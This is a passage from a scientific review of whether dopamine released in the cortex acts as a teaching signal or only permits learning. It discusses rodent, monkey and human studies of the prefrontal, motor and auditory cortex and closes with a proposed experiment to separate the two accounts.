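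It is also unclear whether the 75 fibres respond to unpleasantness or to salience, meaning how strongly an event draws attention, whether good or bad. The response to water had almost levelled off at the largest drops, but stronger shocks increased the response further. With a weaker shock, the majority might have been smaller. The shocks were also rarer, and perhaps more surprising. In comments that *eLife* published with the study by Abe and colleagues, one reviewer argued that the fibres mark whatever is most salient so that the mPFC can devote its resources to it, and that this is not learning in itself.

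Bouchard and colleagues compared dopamine in four regions of the same seven mice: the mPFC, the amygdala (a region involved in emotional learning) and two parts of the striatum. An unexpected puff of air raised dopamine in all four, so a response in the wrong direction to an unpleasant event is not peculiar to the cortex. But the puff had a smaller effect than water in the striatum and a larger one in the mPFC. They modelled each region's response as a weighted sum:

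response = a × sensory intensity + b × reward prediction error

The error had more weight in dopamine signals in both striatal regions than in those in the mPFC and amygdala. When the group added three more regions, the mPFC signals had the greatest weight on sensory intensity relative to the error.

The model relies on the assumption that a puff of air is physically stronger than a drop of water, which is plausible but hard to measure. Its two terms were also correlated at −0.62, which makes their weights hard to separate. The difference between regions remained in another version of the model, in which the correlation was only −0.30. In a further experiment, the size of an unexpected drop varied from 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine in the mPFC was higher for the largest drop than for the smallest, but it tracked drop size less closely than dopamine in the striatum did. This increase may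 not reflect value alone, because a drop 33 times as large also feels different on the tongue.

The same recordings suggest that the mPFC's dopamine signal is more than a weaker copy of the striatum's. In the second before each trial, random fluctuations in dopamine in the two striatal regions tended to coincide, as did those in the mPFC and the amygdala. Bouchard and colleagues found no such link between the mPFC and the striatum. They suggest that some of the same neurons may supply dopamine to both the mPFC and the amygdala.

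### From the outcome to the cue

Abe and colleagues also tested whether the fibres' responses shift to a cue. For about 12 days, six mice heard one tone before water and another before a shock. Each tone lasted two seconds, and the water or shock came one second after it ended. They tracked 47 fibres that responded more to shock and 12 that responded more to water.

On the first day, the shock-preferring fibres responded to both tones about equally. With training, their response to the shock tone grew and their response to the water tone shrank slightly. Their response to the shock itself also declined. This resembles the shift that temporal difference learning predicts, except that the response to a bad outcome is positive. Such a signal could help teach an animal what to watch out for, but not whether to approach or avoid it.

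The water-preferring fibres also responded more to the water tone after training. Their response to the shock tone appeared to grow too, but not significantly, and their overall preference between the tones didn't change. Twelve fibres may have been too few to detect a modest change.

The growing response to the shock tone is hard to explain by physical intensity, because the tones stayed the same throughout training. The response must have depended on what the mice had learned about the tones. The shock-preferring fibres' responses to the tones also differed more on trials when the mouse's licking or facial expression showed that it had told them apart. Dopamine may help the mouse tell the tones apart, or the fibres may respond more once the mouse has recognised the tone.

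All of these fibres lay 30 to 100 micrometres below the surface of the cortex. The microscope couldn't reach the deep layers, where dopamine fibres are densest. Nobody knows whether the same fibres branch into both the shallow and deep layers, so the 75/25 split may not hold for the mPFC as a whole.

A group at Oxford has preliminary evidence that the spatial pattern of dopamine release also changes with learning. For a conference abstract, *Spatial pattern of dopamine release in the frontal cortex encodes reward prediction* (2026), the group used two-photon microscopy to image a dopamine sensor in the dorsal frontal cortex of mice learning which sounds predict a reward. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid. In trained mice, different sounds produced different patterns across the grid, and a statistical decoder predicted the reward better from the pattern than from the average brightness.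 The differences between squares grew as the mice learned to distinguish the sounds.

If this holds up in a full paper, photometry averages would underestimate how much information cortical dopamine carries about reward. But a decoder that uses all 64 squares at once has far more information than any single synapse. The abstract doesn't report whether dopamine fell anywhere when a reward was missing, so it remains unclear whether cortical dopamine signals negative errors.

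### When the reward doesn't come

On the last day of training, Abe and colleagues sometimes played the water tone without delivering water, and saw no drop in the activity of the water-preferring fibres. This was a fairly weak test because the mice may not have firmly expected the water. In the trials analysed for licking, they did not lick in anticipation after 49% of the water tones. Another reviewer also raised the concern that the conditioning was weak.

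The mice in Bouchard's experiment expected the water, since they licked about as much during the tone as after the water arrived. When the water failed to come, dopamine fell below baseline in both striatal regions but rose in the mPFC and the amygdala. Unexpected water also did not release significantly more dopamine in the mPFC than expected water did. Both results count against the idea that dopamine in the mPFC signals a reward prediction error.

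Slow clearance could account for part of this. The tone triggered dopamine release in all four regions, and the mPFC clears dopamine slowly. Some of that dopamine may have remained when the water was due, hiding a dip. It would also have added to the response to expected water but not to unexpected water, making the two responses look more alike.

The sensor's delay makes a dip even harder to see. In the earlier illustration, a half-second pause cut dopamine by 97% in the striatum and 37% in the cortex. If the sensor's 570 milliseconds is an exponential time constant, its reading would fall by at most about 49% in the striatum and 22% in the cortex. Leftover dopamine from the tone could easily hide a 22% dip. But the cortex's own receptors might not detect such a shallow dip either.

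The cortex may also represent reward prediction errors without receiving them through dopamine signals. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (2025) reports that some excitatory neurons in the cortex track these errors, including errors added up over several steps.

### Movement and reward in the motor cortex

In the primary motor cortex (M1), dopamine responds to the animal's movements as well as to their results. In *The role of dopamine-sensitive motor cortical circuits in the development and execution*, Gorkowska-Nosal, Drwiega and colleagues (2026) used a sensor to measure this dopamine in 27 mice that were learning to move a joystick for water. The water came one second after the joystick crossed a threshold, so they could separate the response to the movement from the response to the reward.

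Dopamine rose when the mouse moved the joystick and again when it received water. The first rise was larger when the mouse moved the joystick further and faster. When the group required the mice to push 3 millimetres further for the same drop of water, neither the average speed nor the average dopamine response changed noticeably. The first rise therefore seems to reflect the vigour of the movement and not the effort. The second rise was absent after movements that earned nothing. In the 17 mice that received no water during testing, dopamine drifted slowly back to baseline after the movement. When the group delayed the water from one second to three, dopamine sank when the mice expected the water and rose again when it came. The mice licked more at the expected time even as dopamine sank, so licking alone doesn't explain the second rise.

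Gorkowska-Nosal and colleagues conclude that dopamine in M1 signals reward in real time and may inform the cortex about the consequences of an action. This is a weaker claim than saying that dopamine signals a prediction error. By the end of training, the mice were licking before the water arrived, so they expected it, and the prediction error when it arrived should have become small. But the dopamine response declined slightly in one of the two strains of mice and didn't decline in the other. It looks more like a signal of reward received than of prediction error.

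These results are open to doubt for two reasons. If a mouse couldn't feel whether the joystick had crossed the threshold, the water would have stayed partly surprising. The group also injected the sensor into layer 5 in the strain whose response declined, but into layers 2 and 3 in the other. Dopamine might therefore follow expectations only in the deep layers, which Abe's microscope couldn't reach. The difference in response could equally be due to the strains themselves.

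Alternatively, the first rise could be a prediction error that has shifted earlier, with the mouse's own movement as the cue. Vigorous movements are more likely to cross the threshold, so they should produce a larger error. But such a response should grow with training, and the only change in dopamine that Gorkowska-Nosal and colleagues describe between early and late sessions is that the response to water declines.

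Fibres in the mPFC also become active before some movements. In *Encoding of self-initiated actions in axon terminals of the mesocortical pathway* (2024), Ohtake, Abe and colleagues let mice choose when to press a lever and gave them more sugar water for waiting longer. Activity in 58 fibres began to increase about half a second before the press and did so in the same way after short and long waits. The activity therefore reflected when the mouse would press but not how large a reward it had earned.

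Leemburg, Canonica and Luft (2018), in *Motor skill learning and reward consumption differentially affect VTA activation*, studied the cell bodies of the neurons that send fibres to M1. They injected rats' M1 with a dye that travelled back along these fibres to the VTA. The rats then learned to reach through a gap for food pellets. Afterwards, Leemburg and colleagues stained the VTA for c-fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity.

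After three days of successful learning, 24.8% of the dyed neurons on the side of the brain that controlled the trained paw were dopamine neurons with c-fos. The figure was 4.6% on the other side and 3.1% in untrained rats that got no pellets. Another group received a pellet whenever a learning rat earned one, without having to reach for it. Their figure was 9.8%, which was not a significant increase. The projection also showed little activity in rats that had already mastered the skill and in rats that failed to learn it. The comparison with the failing rats is weak, since they succeeded on only 1.6% of trials and so received hardly any food.

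A reward prediction error doesn't explain this well, even though each success should produce a larger error while the animal is still improving. Suppose a rat expects each reach to succeed at its current success rate. In the third session, 28.8% of 200 trials succeeded with an error of 0.71 each, for a total of about 41. If the rat's expectations lagged behind its improvement, the total could have been as high as 58. Once the rats had mastered the task, 41.2% succeeded with an error of 0.59 each, for a total of about 48. Neurons that signal reward prediction errors should therefore have been about equally active in both sessions. They should also have responded in the rats that got free pellets, because those pellets came at unpredictable times. Other dopamine neurons in the VTA did respond to the free pellets.

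Leemburg and colleagues call dopamine in M1 a "permissive factor" that keeps the cortex in a learning state. Their c-fos results fit that role better than a teaching signal, although c-fos accumulates over a session and can't show a burst after a particular reach. The lack of c-fos after mastery is hard to reconcile with the joystick experiment, in which dopamine in M1 still rose after each drop of water late in training. Short bursts may be too weak to trigger c-fos, or the sensor in M1 may have picked up some noradrenaline, which Bouchard checked for only in the mPFC.

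### Recordings from monkeys and humans

Fast recordings of dopamine in the primate cortex are rare. *Fluorescence detection of dopamine signaling to the primate striatum* (Yan, Amita and colleagues, 2025) used a sensor to detect brief dopamine changes in monkeys performing a task, but only in the striatum. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* (Shehreen, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) sampled both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In the striatum, dopamine was the best single indicator of whether a monkey was working or resting. In the prefrontal cortex, the best indicators were the inhibitory messenger GABA and choline, from which neurons make acetylcholine. Each sample took 20 minutes, far too long to detect a prediction error about a single outcome.

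The best evidence for a signed error in the cortex comes from people. *Dopamine dynamics in human anterior cingulate cortex are shaped by Pavlovian biases* (Nazemorroaya, 2026) reports estimates of dopamine from electrodes that doctors had implanted in epilepsy patients. For each picture, the patients had to learn whether to press a button or hold still to win a reward or avoid a punishment. People reflexively tend to act when they expect a reward and to hold still when they expect a punishment. Some pictures required the patients to follow this tendency, and others required them to override it.

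When the correct response matched the reflex, dopamine after the outcome increased with the prediction error, as it does in the striatum. When the correct response went against the reflex, the relationship reversed, so better-than-expected outcomes went with lower dopamine. This reversal is expected if the signal reflects whether to trust the reflex, but not if it reflects the value of the action. For example, if pressing the button avoids a punishment, that success is evidence against the urge to hold still.

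*Dopamine dynamics in human anterior cingulate cortex during Pavlovian-instrumental conflict* (2026), a preprint on the recordings, interprets them similarly, proposing that dopamine helps people learn general policies for behaviour as well as the values of particular situations and actions. Of the recordings discussed here, these come closest to showing a teaching signal, but they come from patients and show a correlation with learning, not a change in any synapse. If cortical synapses do learn from this signal, they would learn when to override a reflex, and the values of individual actions would have to come from elsewhere.

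## Does cortical learning depend on dopamine released in the cortex?

Recordings show when dopamine rises in the cortex, but not whether learning depends on the rise. To test this, researchers have destroyed, silenced or stimulated dopamine fibres in parts of the cortex, or blocked dopamine receptors there. The clearest results come from the primary motor cortex (M1) of rats and mice, where a loss of dopamine impairs learning a new skill but not performing one the animal already has. This is good evidence that dopamine in M1 contributes to learning. It is weaker evidence that dopamine teaches the cortex, because most of the experiments would have given the same results if dopamine only permitted plasticity.

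### Removing dopamine from the motor cortex

Molina-Luna, Pekanovic and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity*, trained rats to reach for food pellets with one forepaw. Before the main training, they injected the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine into the part of M1 that controls that paw. The toxin destroys both dopamine and noradrenaline fibres, so six rats also received a drug that protects the noradrenaline fibres. Over six days, these rats learned significantly less than eleven rats that had received a harmless injection. Another six rats lost their noradrenaline fibres instead. They did slightly worse than normal, but the group was too small to tell whether noradrenaline also matters.

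Ten more rats got the toxin only after learning the task, and their success rate didn't change. The rats in the learning experiment also started new attempts about as promptly as the others. So neither clumsiness nor a loss of interest in the pellets explains the result well.

The toxin removed only part of the dopamine supply. TH, an enzyme that marks both dopamine and noradrenaline fibres, was 34% lower in the injected hemisphere than in the other. The loss of dopamine fibres was probably larger, because some of the remaining TH was in noradrenaline fibres, which were protected from the toxin. Some TH staining persisted in the deep layers, however, and the rats still learned to some extent. The surviving dopamine fibres may have supported this learning, or M1 may be able to learn without dopamine. Molina-Luna and colleagues suggest that other messengers partly make up for the loss.

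The group then tried to restore learning in a new set of rats, which again did poorly over six days of training after receiving the toxin. Small pumps then delivered either levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine, or an inactive fluid into M1. The rats given levodopa caught up with normal rats within three to four days, while the others didn't improve. After six days of rest, with the pumps removed, the levodopa rats still did better than the untreated ones (p = 0.049), which suggests that they had learned the skill and hadn't just performed better while the drug was present. But each group had only seven rats, and the difference between the groups during treatment was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the recovery is less certain than the learning curves suggest.

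The pumps delivered levodopa at a steady rate, whether the last reach had succeeded or failed. A steady supply gives M1 no information about outcomes, so if it restores learning, M1 may only need dopamine to be present. However, the toxin had spared some fibres, which could have turned the levodopa into dopamine and released it in their usual bursts. A drug that activates dopamine receptors directly would avoid this problem, because fibres could not release it in bursts. If such a drug fully restored learning, it would be hard to argue that dopamine teaches M1 this skill.

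Blocking dopamine receptors had a similar effect to destroying the fibres. Molina-Luna and colleagues injected drugs that block either the D1 or the D2 family of receptors into M1 on the second and third days of training, and success rates stayed below those of control rats. After the injections stopped, the rats took up to three days to catch up. If the drugs had only interfered with movement, the rats should have performed normally as soon as the injections stopped. A D2 blocker also made no significant difference to five rats that already knew the task.

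Drugs injected into M1 can leak into neighbouring regions. To check for this, the group injected the D2 blocker into the upper striatum of ten rats and the prefrontal cortex of six, and found no significant effect on learning. Leakage into those regions is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of the M1 injections. Striatal dopamine may still matter for the skill, because the group blocked only one family of receptors there, and an injection sized for M1 may reach only a small part of the much larger striatum.

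### What dopamine does to synapses in the motor cortex

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after intense or paired activity. When rats learn to reach for pellets, connections in M1 become stronger and have less capacity for further LTP, which suggests that the skill depends on LTP. Molina-Luna and colleagues therefore took slices of rat M1 and stimulated connections in the upper layers until they stopped strengthening. In normal fluid, the responses grew to 143% of their starting size. They reached only 111% with a drug that blocks D2 dopamine receptors, and 112% with one that blocks D1 receptors. Neither drug changed the responses before the stimulation, so the drugs impaired plasticity without impairing ordinary signalling between cells.

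The cut had separated these connections from the basal ganglia, so dopamine must have affected them by acting within the cortex. The slice experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that dopamine directly affects cortical plasticity. But any dopamine in the slice came from severed fibres, perhaps because the electrical stimulation excited them too. A slice receives no rewards, so the connections strengthened without any information about outcomes, as one would expect if dopamine were permissive.

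*Impaired synaptic plasticity in the primary motor cortex and motor skill consolidation*, a conference abstract, reports a similar reduction in living rats. LTP in M1 reached 133% in four control rats and 111% in three rats that had lost dopamine. On the first day of reaching practice, both groups got the pellet on the first try about 30% of the time. This fits the idea that dopamine helps rats retain a skill from one day to the next, but the groups are very small.

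One way dopamine could permit LTP is by widening the window of time within which activity in the sending and receiving cells can strengthen their connection. *Cerebellum in Levodopa-Induced Dyskinesias*, a review, describes evidence that D1 receptors in M1 widen this window and make synapses more sensitive. More synapses could then be strengthened when dopamine is present, but the cells' own activity would still determine which ones.

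In *Dynamic Re-wiring of Neural Circuits in the Motor Cortex in Mouse Models*, Guo, Xiong and colleagues (2015) also found that LTP in M1 needs dopamine, but only through D1 receptors. In mouse slices, responses grew to 162% of baseline without a blocker, 114% with a D1 blocker and 177% with a D2 blocker. The studies may disagree about D2 because Guo's group measured inputs to cells in layer V, whereas Molina-Luna's group measured connections within layers II and III.

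Guo's group also studied long-term depression, a lasting weakening of a connection. In slices from three-week-old mice, slow stimulation reduced responses to 69% of baseline, but it caused no weakening if the mice had first received reserpine, a drug that depletes dopamine. Reserpine also impaired LTP in older mice. So without dopamine, synapses lost much of their ability both to strengthen and to weaken, as the permissive rule predicts when the gain is close to zero. If dopamine were a signed error, depleting it should act like a constant negative error and reverse the changes.

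The evidence is limited because reserpine also depletes noradrenaline and serotonin, and because the long-term depression results come from five cells in each condition. Guo's group got much the same result for long-term potentiation with the more selective toxin that Molina-Luna's group had used. They could not run the equivalent test for long-term depression in adult mice, because the stimulation didn't weaken these connections in adults even when dopamine was present.

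The group's microscope images fit the permissive rule less well. Most excitatory synapses are on spines, tiny protrusions on a neuron's dendrites. The group photographed the same dendrites in living mice before injecting the toxin and eight days after. The table gives the percentages of spines lost and gained.

| Where the group injected the toxin | Spines lost | Spines gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (sham surgery) | 9.8% | 6.6% |
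| M1 | 16.3% | 10.9% |
| Upper outer striatum | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| Both | 17.3% | 11.3% |

Adding the striatal injection to the M1 injection made little difference, so most of the effect seems to arise within M1. The striatal injection alone also seemed to raise turnover. This could reflect a signal arriving through the basal ganglia, but the injection also reduced TH staining in M1 by about 30%, so that explanation is hard to separate from dopamine loss in M1 itself.

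Losing dopamine sped up the turnover of spines even though LTP failed. If dopamine simply scaled all plasticity up or down, turnover should have slowed. Dopamine in M1 seems to stabilise connections as well as allowing them to strengthen, and each receptor family may restrain a different half of the turnover process. When Guo and colleagues gave mice a D1 blocker, spines disappeared faster but formed at the normal rate. With D2 blockers, spines formed faster but disappeared at the normal rate. The drugs went to the whole body, but the group confirmed part of the result in brain slices, where they used a laser to release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, next to a bare stretch of dendrite. A new spine grew in about 12% of attempts normally and in about 30% with a D2 blocker.

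The effect seems specific to certain areas. After the group killed midbrain dopamine neurons with another toxin, MPTP, spine turnover rose in M1 but not in the neighbouring barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. LTP in the barrel cortex also persisted after dopamine depletion. This fits the anatomy, since primary sensory areas in rodents receive few dopamine fibres. Findings from M1 may therefore not apply to the whole cortex.

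Mice given MPTP were also worse at learning to reach for pellets. About 20% of the spines that formed in their first two days of training remained a month later, compared with 39% in normal mice. Losing these spines could plausibly weaken the memory of the skill. But MPTP also removes dopamine from the striatum, and the treated mice already did worse on the first day (23% success compared with 38%), so they may have had trouble with the movement itself.

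### Silencing the neurons that supply M1

Hosp, Pekanovic and colleagues (2011), in *Dopaminergic Projections from Midbrain to Primary Motor Cortex Mediate Motor Skill Learning*, traced the dopamine fibres in rat M1 back to the VTA. When they stimulated the VTA electrically, cells in M1 produced c-fos, the protein that marks strong activity, and dopamine blockers injected into the cortex prevented this. Destroying the midbrain neurons completely prevented rats from learning the reaching task, whereas toxin injected into M1 had only impaired learning.

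The midbrain toxin may have removed more of M1's dopamine, or it may have harmed learning by removing dopamine elsewhere. To see whether the same neurons supply M1 and other areas, Hosp, Nolan and Luft (2015), in *Topography and collateralization of dopaminergic projections to primary motor cortex in rats*, injected one dye into the forelimb area of M1 and another into a different target, then looked for midbrain neurons that had taken up both. On average, 537 dopamine neurons per rat supplied the forelimb area, but only about five of these also supplied the prefrontal cortex and about six the nucleus accumbens. The neurons that supply M1 are also higher up and further forward in the midbrain than the others, so a well-placed injection could destroy them while sparing most of the rest.

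This makes damage to the prefrontal cortex or the nucleus accumbens a less likely explanation. However, the tracing experiment didn't include the upper striatum, which is important for movement. If many of the neurons that project to M1 also send branches there, destroying them would also impair the basal ganglia.

In *VTA projections to M1 are essential for reorganization of layer 2-3 network*, Ghanayim, Benisty and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the upper layers of M1 while animals learned a task that required dexterity. Average activity stayed the same, but the pattern of which neurons were active together gradually changed towards that of an expert. Neurons that had responded to a tone also came to signal whether the attempt had succeeded or failed. None of these changes took place when the group inhibited M1's dopamine input from the VTA during learning. As in the earlier work,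 blocking dopamine left learned skills intact, according to Technology Networks' *Dopamine's Role in Learning New Motor Skills Revealed*.

Dopamine may not be what gives M1 its information about success and failure, because failing to learn could itself change M1's activity. An animal that doesn't learn the task won't develop an expert's pattern of activity, whatever the reason, and its neurons will have fewer successes to respond to. Testing this would require animals that fail to learn for another reason while their dopamine is intact. If success and failure signals still appeared in their M1, dopamine would be a better candidate for the source of those signals.

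The method of inhibition also limits the conclusion. Ghanayim and colleagues used chemogenetics, in which a drug acts on receptors that experimenters have added to chosen neurons. The drug usually works for hours, so it reduces background dopamine as well as any burst after a reward. Gorkowska-Nosal and colleagues similarly note that research in this area had concentrated on the long-term consequences of losing dopamine or inhibiting the VTA. To test the outcome signal, researchers would have to remove the rise in dopamine after each reward without changing the background level.

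### Avoidance learning and the prefrontal cortex

An experiment on the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) came closer to removing dopamine at particular moments. In *Prefrontal dopamine activity is critical for rapid threat avoidance learning*, Zeidler, Fernandez Gomez and colleagues (2024) put mice in a chamber with a safe platform on one side and a source of reward on the other. Nine times a day for three days, the mice heard a 30-second tone that ended with a two-second foot shock, which they could avoid by getting onto the platform in time. During each tone and shock, the researchers used light to silence the VTA's dopamine fibres in the mPFC.

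These mice avoided fewer shocks than control mice, especially on the first day and early on the second. They more often jumped onto the platform after the shock had started. Yet they froze at the tone as much as the controls did, so they seem to have learned that it predicted a shock. They also learned to use the platform to avoid the shock, but more slowly than the controls.

The group also checked that silencing affected learning and not only performance. In a one-day version of the task, silenced mice again avoided fewer shocks. The next day, without any silencing, they still spent less time on the platform during the tone. Silencing had no effect in mice that already knew the task. The light is more precise than toxins and drugs in both place and time, but it was on during the tone, the mouse's response and the shock, so the dopamine that mattered could have been released at any of these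 moments.

Zeidler and colleagues fitted a prediction-error model of the platform's value to the mice's choices. The learning rate tended to fall over the three days in control mice but not in silenced mice. In a version with separate rates for failures and successes, control mice learned mainly from shocks at first and later mainly from successful avoidance, while silenced mice continued to learn mainly from shocks. The group concludes that dopamine in the mPFC influences learning rates, which would make it a permissive signal. But the model calculates the error itself and leaves the learning rate free to vary, so removing an error signal would probably also have changed the fitted learning rate.

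The group's recordings are more consistent with a teaching role. Dopamine in the mPFC rose after a shock and fell when a mouse avoided one, and both responses shrank with experience. These changes could signal an error in predicting punishment. If so, a fall would mean that things went better than expected, the reverse of a reward prediction error. Silencing the fibres throughout the tone can't show whether the mPFC uses the direction of these changes.

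How much the mPFC matters for avoidance is also uncertain. *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* points out that the platform task tests a conflict between safety and reward, which isn't part of ordinary avoidance. Damaging the mPFC has had mixed effects on performance in ordinary avoidance tasks. In one study of rats, damage before training slowed learning, but damage after training had no effect. The conflict can't fully explain Zeidler's result, because the one-day version of the task didn't include it. Both sets of results are compatible with the mPFC and its dopamine playing a modest role, speeding up learning that other regions can support alone.

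*Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning*, a review, describes drug experiments in which animals needed active dopamine receptors in the mPFC to express a learned fear. These results seem to contradict Zeidler's finding that mice froze normally after the VTA's fibres were silenced. The results may differ because receptor blockers also counteract any dopamine from noradrenaline neurons, which the review counts as a second source in the mPFC, while silencing the VTA's fibres doesn't.

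Distinguishing learning from short-term memory is especially important in the prefrontal cortex. In 1979 Thomas Brozoski and colleagues depleted dopamine in part of the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. The monkeys then did badly on a task in which they had to alternate between left and right after a delay, almost as badly as if they had lost that part of the cortex. Drugs that restore or imitate dopamine reversed the problem. The task requires a monkey to remember its last choice for a few seconds, and a monkey that can't do so will also be slow to learn many new tasks, even if its synapses change normally. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the prefrontal cortex needs dopamine to work properly, but it provides little evidence about whether dopamine teaches it.

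### Adding dopamine while an animal listens or looks

If dopamine can teach the cortex, adding it at the right moment should change what the cortex learns. In 2001 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, tested this in the auditory cortex of rats. They placed electrodes in the VTA and set the current high enough that the rats would press a bar to receive it. They then played a 9-kilohertz tone and stimulated the VTA half a second to a second after the tone began. They repeated this pairing every 12 to 28 seconds in two-hour sessions on 20 days, so each rat received roughly 7,200 pairings.

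In untrained rats, 23% of the primary auditory cortex responded best to frequencies around 9 kilohertz. In rats that had received the pairings, the share was 33%, and the areas for neighbouring frequencies had shrunk. In a second auditory area, where cells normally respond poorly to tones, many cells became sharply tuned to 9 kilohertz. The group found no such changes after tones alone, after stimulation alone, or when rats received dopamine blockers before each session.

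These results show that activity starting in the VTA can reshape a sensory map, but they don't show that dopamine released in the auditory cortex is responsible. The blockers reached the whole body, and electrical current excites any neurons near the electrode, not just those that release dopamine. Hosp and colleagues found TH in only 17% of the midbrain neurons that project to the forelimb area of M1 and in 30% of those that project to the prefrontal cortex, so most of the fibres from the midbrain to these areas may not release dopamine. The VTA also excites other systems that promote cortical plasticity, including one that releases acetylcholine.

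The most interesting result is that the effect of stimulation depended on when the tone was played. In three more rats, the San Francisco group played a 4-kilohertz tone half a second before each stimulation and a 9-kilohertz tone half a second after it. The area for 4 kilohertz grew, and the area for 9 kilohertz shrank. The shrinkage does not seem to require competition between the two tones, because in a later experiment the area for a tone that followed the stimulation also shrank when there was no competing tone.

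A simple permissive signal doesn't explain this. Each tone should have produced similar local activity in the auditory cortex whether it came before or after the stimulation. If that activity alone determined the direction of change, both areas should have changed in the same direction. Something triggered by the stimulation therefore seems to have influenced the direction, which is the strongest hint of instruction in any of the experiments on the cortex. But the experimenters varied only the timing of the stimulation and never lowered dopamine, so the results don't show that a dip has the opposite effect to a burst. They also don't show whether any instruction reached the auditory cortex directly or through the basal ganglia.

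Other experiments measured the immediate effects of VTA stimulation on the auditory cortex. Lou, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Ventral tegmental area activation promotes firing precision and strength through circuit inhibition*, recorded from inside individual neurons and found that their responses to sounds became stronger, briefer and more reliable. Brunk, Deane and colleagues (2019), in *Optogenetic stimulation of the VTA modulates a frequency-specific gain of thalamocortical inputs*, found that activating the VTA with light changed how strongly the deep layers of the auditory cortex in anaesthetised gerbils responded to input from the thalamus. They call the VTA's input a "teaching signal" in their abstract, but they measured an immediate change in responses and did not test learning.

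The timing experiment makes it unlikely that these immediate effects explain the larger area for the paired tone, even though a stronger response could lead to more plasticity. On each trial, the 4-kilohertz tone came before the stimulation, too early for a brief boost to strengthen the response to it. The 9-kilohertz tone came just after the stimulation, when a boost should have been strongest, but its area shrank.

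*Sound-evoked adenosine release in cooperation with neuromodulatory circuits permits auditory cortical plasticity* suggests a slower mechanism. In the auditory cortex of adult mice, sounds trigger the release of adenosine, which appears to limit plasticity. After five pairings of noise with VTA stimulation, the noise triggered less adenosine release. Stimulating the nucleus basalis, the source of much of the cortex's acetylcholine, had a similar effect. Either region therefore seems able to permit plasticity by reducing adenosine release, but this doesn't explain why the order of the tone and the stimulation matters.

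John Arsenault and Wim Vanduffel reported a similar effect in monkeys in 2019. Stimulating the VTA while macaques saw a picture irrelevant to their task strengthened the response to that picture in brain scans. The monkeys also became better at telling it apart from others. Dopamine fibres are more widespread in the macaque cortex than in the rat's, so a direct effect on visual areas is more plausible in macaques. But the stimulation was again in the midbrain, so it would have affected the striatum as well.

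### Stimulating the fibres within the prefrontal cortex

Light can activate dopamine fibres in the cortex without exciting the whole midbrain. In 2016 Andrei Popescu and colleagues used light to stimulate the VTA's fibres in the mPFC of mice. The mice treated the stimulation as neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and it didn't change behaviour they had already learned. But after the researchers repeatedly paired a sound with stimulation, the mice were faster to learn a task that required telling that sound from others, whether the task involved a reward or a punishment. Silencing the fibres doesn't seem to be pleasant or unpleasant either, since Zeidler and colleagues found that mice neither sought out nor avoided the place where the fibres were silenced.

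Mice will work for a burst of dopamine in the striatum, so if many impulses had travelled back along the fibres to the striatum, the mice should have found the stimulation rewarding. Their indifference suggests that the stimulation stayed mostly within the mPFC. Their indifference also counts against the idea that dopamine in the mPFC strengthens whatever action the animal has just taken. It doesn't rule out all teaching, since the mPFC could learn which sounds matter without making the mouse want more stimulation.

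The pattern of stimulation also matters. Ian Ellwood and colleagues reported in 2017 that bursts made mice depart from a learned strategy, while steady stimulation made them stick to it. Stimulation could have affected ongoing activity rather than learning. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* likewise describes an experiment in which dopamine made mPFC responses, particularly those to unpleasant events, stand out more from background activity.

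Some dopamine neurons also release glutamate, which can excite cortical cells within milliseconds. Stimulating their fibres with light would release both messengers, so dopamine might not be the cause of a change in behaviour. Researchers can test this by injecting dopamine blockers into the same patch of cortex. If the behaviour still changes, glutamate or another messenger is probably responsible.

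### Permission or instruction?

Triggering well-timed bursts of dopamine in the cortex would not settle whether it teaches or only permits learning, because both kinds of signal could produce the same result. Suppose an experimenter activates the dopamine fibres in M1 whenever a mouse pushes a joystick to the left, and the mouse begins to push left more often. A permissive signal could have this effect if every push slightly strengthens the synapses that produced it and dopamine enlarges the change. Because dopamine arrives only after left pushes, the synapses for pushing left would gain more than those for pushing right.

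Silencing the fibres after left pushes wouldn't settle the question either, at least if the experimenter only watched the mouse's behaviour. If dopamine teaches, the synapses for pushing left would weaken. If it only permits learning, they would grow more slowly than those for pushing right. The mouse would come to favour the right in both cases, so the experimenter has to measure the synapses to tell them apart.

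A suitable experiment would resemble the one Fisher's group ran in the striatum. Researchers would repeatedly stimulate an input to a neuron in M1 of a living animal and make the neuron fire just afterwards. About a second after each pairing, they would briefly activate the dopamine fibres in M1, leave them alone or silence them. They would measure the connection again once dopamine had returned to normal, so that they didn't mistake an immediate effect on the cell's excitability for a lasting change.

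The two rules make different predictions. For teaching, take a learning rate of 0.1, an eligibility trace of 0.5, and errors of 1, 0 and −1. For permission, suppose that the pairing alone strengthens the synapse by 0.05, and that dopamine multiplies this by 2 after a burst, by 1 at its normal level and by 0.2 during a pause. Each pairing would then change the connection as follows:

| Dopamine after the pairing | If dopamine teaches | If dopamine permits |
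|---|---|---|
| Burst | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Normal level | 0 | +0.05 |
| Pause | −0.05 | +0.01 |

A burst strengthens the connection under both rules, so only the other two conditions can distinguish the rules, and the pause does so most clearly. One would then repeat the experiment with the order of firing reversed, since that order may weaken the connection on its own. A permissive signal would never turn this weakening into strengthening, however much or little dopamine the fibres released.

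The pause is also the hardest part to do, because M1 may clear dopamine as slowly as the prefrontal cortex does. At the illustrative half-life used earlier, silencing would take three seconds to lower dopamine by about 94%, and by then the eligibility trace might have faded. It would make sense to vary the delay of the burst first, to find out how long the trace lasts in M1. A slice would be easier to work with, but its severed fibres release little dopamine on their own, so a pause would have hardly any background dopamine to reduce.

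One would also need to measure dopamine in the striatum at the same time, to make sure that impulses from the cortical fibres weren't changing it there. Finally, one should repeat the experiment with dopamine blockers in M1. If a pause still weakened the connection, the cause would have to be some other messenger that the fibres release.

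## Can reward reach the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus?

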